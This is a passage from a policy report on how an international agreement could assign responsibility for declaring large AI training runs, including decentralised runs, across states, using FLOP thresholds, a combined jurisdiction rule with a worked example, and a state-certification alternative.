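All these runs are far smaller than the largest centralised ones. A comparison in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI roughly estimates that even GPT-4o, released in 2024, used 80 times as much as Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B would have needed about 210 times as much compute to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

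Epoch AI found that decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the largest runs had recently grown fivefold a year. It thinks decentralised runs are unlikely to catch up this decade, but they could reach a fixed threshold sooner. At twentyfold growth, they would go from the size of Covenant-72B to more than 10^26 FLOP in less than two years. However, runs in 2026 show little sign of such growth, since Covenant-72B is within the range that Epoch AI had already reported in December 2025.

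Experts disagree about the technical limits of decentralized training. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the researcher Ege Erdil argues that the internet is too slow and unreliable to train a leading model on ordinary computers, though several small data centres might manage it. Epoch AI is more optimistic about the technology but doubts that anyone will assemble enough chips. A network with the peak computing power of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could perform about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Infrastructure worth as much as Bitcoin's could reach 3×10^27.

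Parties would already have to report both the Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B training runs under the lower thresholds in MIRI's web draft.

A rule based on where the computers are would work badly for training runs split among separate participants. A typical Covenant-72B participant needed eight Nvidia B200 chips. *Orion-100B*, a post by the rival developer Macrocosmos, prices eight of them at about 50 dollars an hour. That is expensive for a hobbyist, but eight chips are far too few for a government to notice.

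The better approach is to look for whoever manages the run. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, a post from the Covenant project, invited anyone in the world to join a training run without approval. But a validating program chose at most 20 contributions to use in each round. The project team also adjusted the training schedule during the run, partly because fewer machines were contributing than planned.

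Pluralis-8B also had a manager, Pluralis Research. The company ran a service that admitted each machine, assigned it to a part of the model and could exclude it by refusing to renew its credentials. The company also recorded which machines were present, so it could have declared the run and stopped it. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), from the company, nevertheless write in *Agora* that no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster, and that each participant holds only a part of the model.

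An agreement could define the developer of a decentralised run as the person or company that admits contributors or selects their work. The parties could then use the usual rules to identify the responsible state. If the software ran with nobody in charge, no one would meet this definition, and the parties would have to search for the chips instead. Baker and colleagues include large decentralised collections of chips among the things that verifiers must be able to find.

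### A combined rule

The rule below was created for this report from parts of the tax, aviation, chemical weapons and American cloud rules.

1. The ultimate parent's state declares the whole run before it begins, and the international body gives the run a number. The same state stays responsible until the run ends.
2. Each host state reports the computation on its territory under that number, starting at 10^25 FLOP. Its data centres refuse jobs of that size without a number.
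3. If the parent's state is not a party, or no declaration has arrived by a fixed date, the state where staff start and supervise the run must declare it.
4. If two states claim the parent, it belongs to the one where the group had the larger payroll in its last completed financial year. If that does not settle the matter, it belongs to the state of incorporation.

The tie-breaker resembles the default in the minimum-tax rules, whose first test is tax paid. Payroll is a better first test for AI developers because many make losses and pay little tax on profits. Payroll for a completed year also cannot change when the managers move.

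States A and B both claim the example firm's parent company as their own. The group pays nobody in State A, so State B declares the full 2×10^26 FLOP. State C reports 0.2×10^26 and State D reports 0.9×10^26, for a combined 1.1×10^26, or 55% of the total. The remaining 0.9×10^26 FLOP was in State E, and no host state confirms it.

Inspectors can still test that figure by reading the code in State C and estimating the total from the size of the model and its training data. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens, needs about 2×10^26 FLOP, so the 0.9×10^26 that the host states cannot account for must have been done elsewhere. At the chip rental price assumed earlier, an auditor in State B should also find a payment of about $50 million for State E's share.

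Comparing the declaration with host states' reports works poorly against a firm that lies carefully. If the firm leaves out State E and declares only 1.1×10^26 FLOP, the host states' figures match the declaration exactly. If it also moves 0.2×10^26 FLOP from State D to State E, the parties see only 0.9×10^26 and the firm can claim that it owes no declaration. An engineer willing to report the truth would then be more useful than any comparison of figures.

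The combined rule gives these results in the variations:

| Case | State that declares the whole run | Share that host states can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | B | 55% |
| Parent moves to State E before the run | C | 55% |
| Company from State G buys the parent on day 50 | B, until the run ends | 55% |
| Joint run, with half the computation in State G | B or G files, and both answer | 78% |
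| Sister company in State G does the later training | B | 55% |
| Parent and laboratory both move to State E | None | 55%, if data centres accept the job |
| Decentralised run | The state of the company that manages it | Almost nothing |

The joint run does better because the second developer uses computers in State G, which is a party, and the example firm needs only half as much computing from each of its own sites.

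### Objections to the combined rule

States B, C and D would all send documents about one run. This is a modest burden for developers. On Belfield's figures, five to ten companies each starting one or two large runs a year would produce 5 to 20 declarations annually. Data centres would have more to do because the reporting threshold is low, but raising it would let a firm hide more computation by splitting the run.

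A more serious worry is that more governments would hold sensitive information. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose secrets. Even if State D received only the run number, its officials would learn that a large run had started and might tell a competitor. The international body could keep the total secret from host states until the run ended, but it could not hide State D's own share, which is almost half.

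A government that wants to avoid the duty could also dispute the tie-breaker by arguing over how to count contractors, or staff who divide their time between two countries. State B should therefore have to declare the run while the dispute continues. Payroll also wouldn't settle a political claim like China's over Manus.

The objection from host states is the hardest to answer. Malaysia, for example, has large data centres but no leading AI developer. A country in that position would have to pass laws, collect reports and check them, while most of the profit from the models went elsewhere. It could also lose customers to State E, which would require nothing from them. The parties could pay for a host state's inspectors and limit its duty to taking proper care. They would probably have to restrict chip exports to non-party hosts too, or joining would put State D at a disadvantage.

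### Certifying states instead of firms

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than firms. It would set minimum standards and check that each state had adopted them in law and could enforce them. Certified states would refuse products whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified state, and could stop exporting chips to uncertified states. In aviation, the United States can similarly ban a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls short of ICAO standards.

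Trager and colleagues suggest that each state could issue three kinds of licence:

- for models above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP
- for firms that train models with more than a set amount of computation
- for data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips

Data centres could not supply unlicensed firms or projects, and developers would have to send the national regulator information about a model before creating it.

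Suppose every state in the example except State E has a certificate. State G would have to keep the finished model out, even though only 45% of the model's training took place in State E. To avoid this, the firm would have to move that work to a certified state, or State E would have to earn a certificate. This is a much stronger response to State E than the combined rule. It would also work if the firm moved its parent company, laboratory and computers to State E, as long as it still wanted to sell the model elsewhere.

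But State G would first have to find out where the training took place. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods. An import ban would not affect a firm that kept the model for its own use, though limits on chip exports might.

Certification also does not determine which state should license a multinational. States C and D can license the data centres on their territory, and State C is the natural one to license the model. But States A, B and C could each claim the firm, or leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues expect national regulators to deal with "local firms". The organization they propose would monitor a firm directly only at the request of the state "which holds jurisdiction over those firms". For the example firm, that phrase is as unclear as "any entity within its jurisdiction" in MIRI's Article IV.

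The licences would at least make the firm look for a responsible state, because no certified data centre could serve it without one. The firm would probably choose the most lenient state available, so the organization would have to check whether State A could really supervise a developer that has only an address there.

Withdrawing a certificate is a blunt penalty. If State C lost its certificate over one undeclared run, every AI company there could lose its foreign customers, so the organization would probably act only after repeated failures. Acting against the United States or China would be even harder. Trager and colleagues note that the interests of powerful states diverge more over AI than over aviation, and that the strict version of their scheme could fall apart if a major market left.

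Certification would be more useful as a way to penalize states that break the combined rule. The rule would name the state that must declare each run, and the organization would review that state's record of declarations before renewing its certificate. State B would then have a commercial reason to make sure the example firm's declaration was complete and on time.
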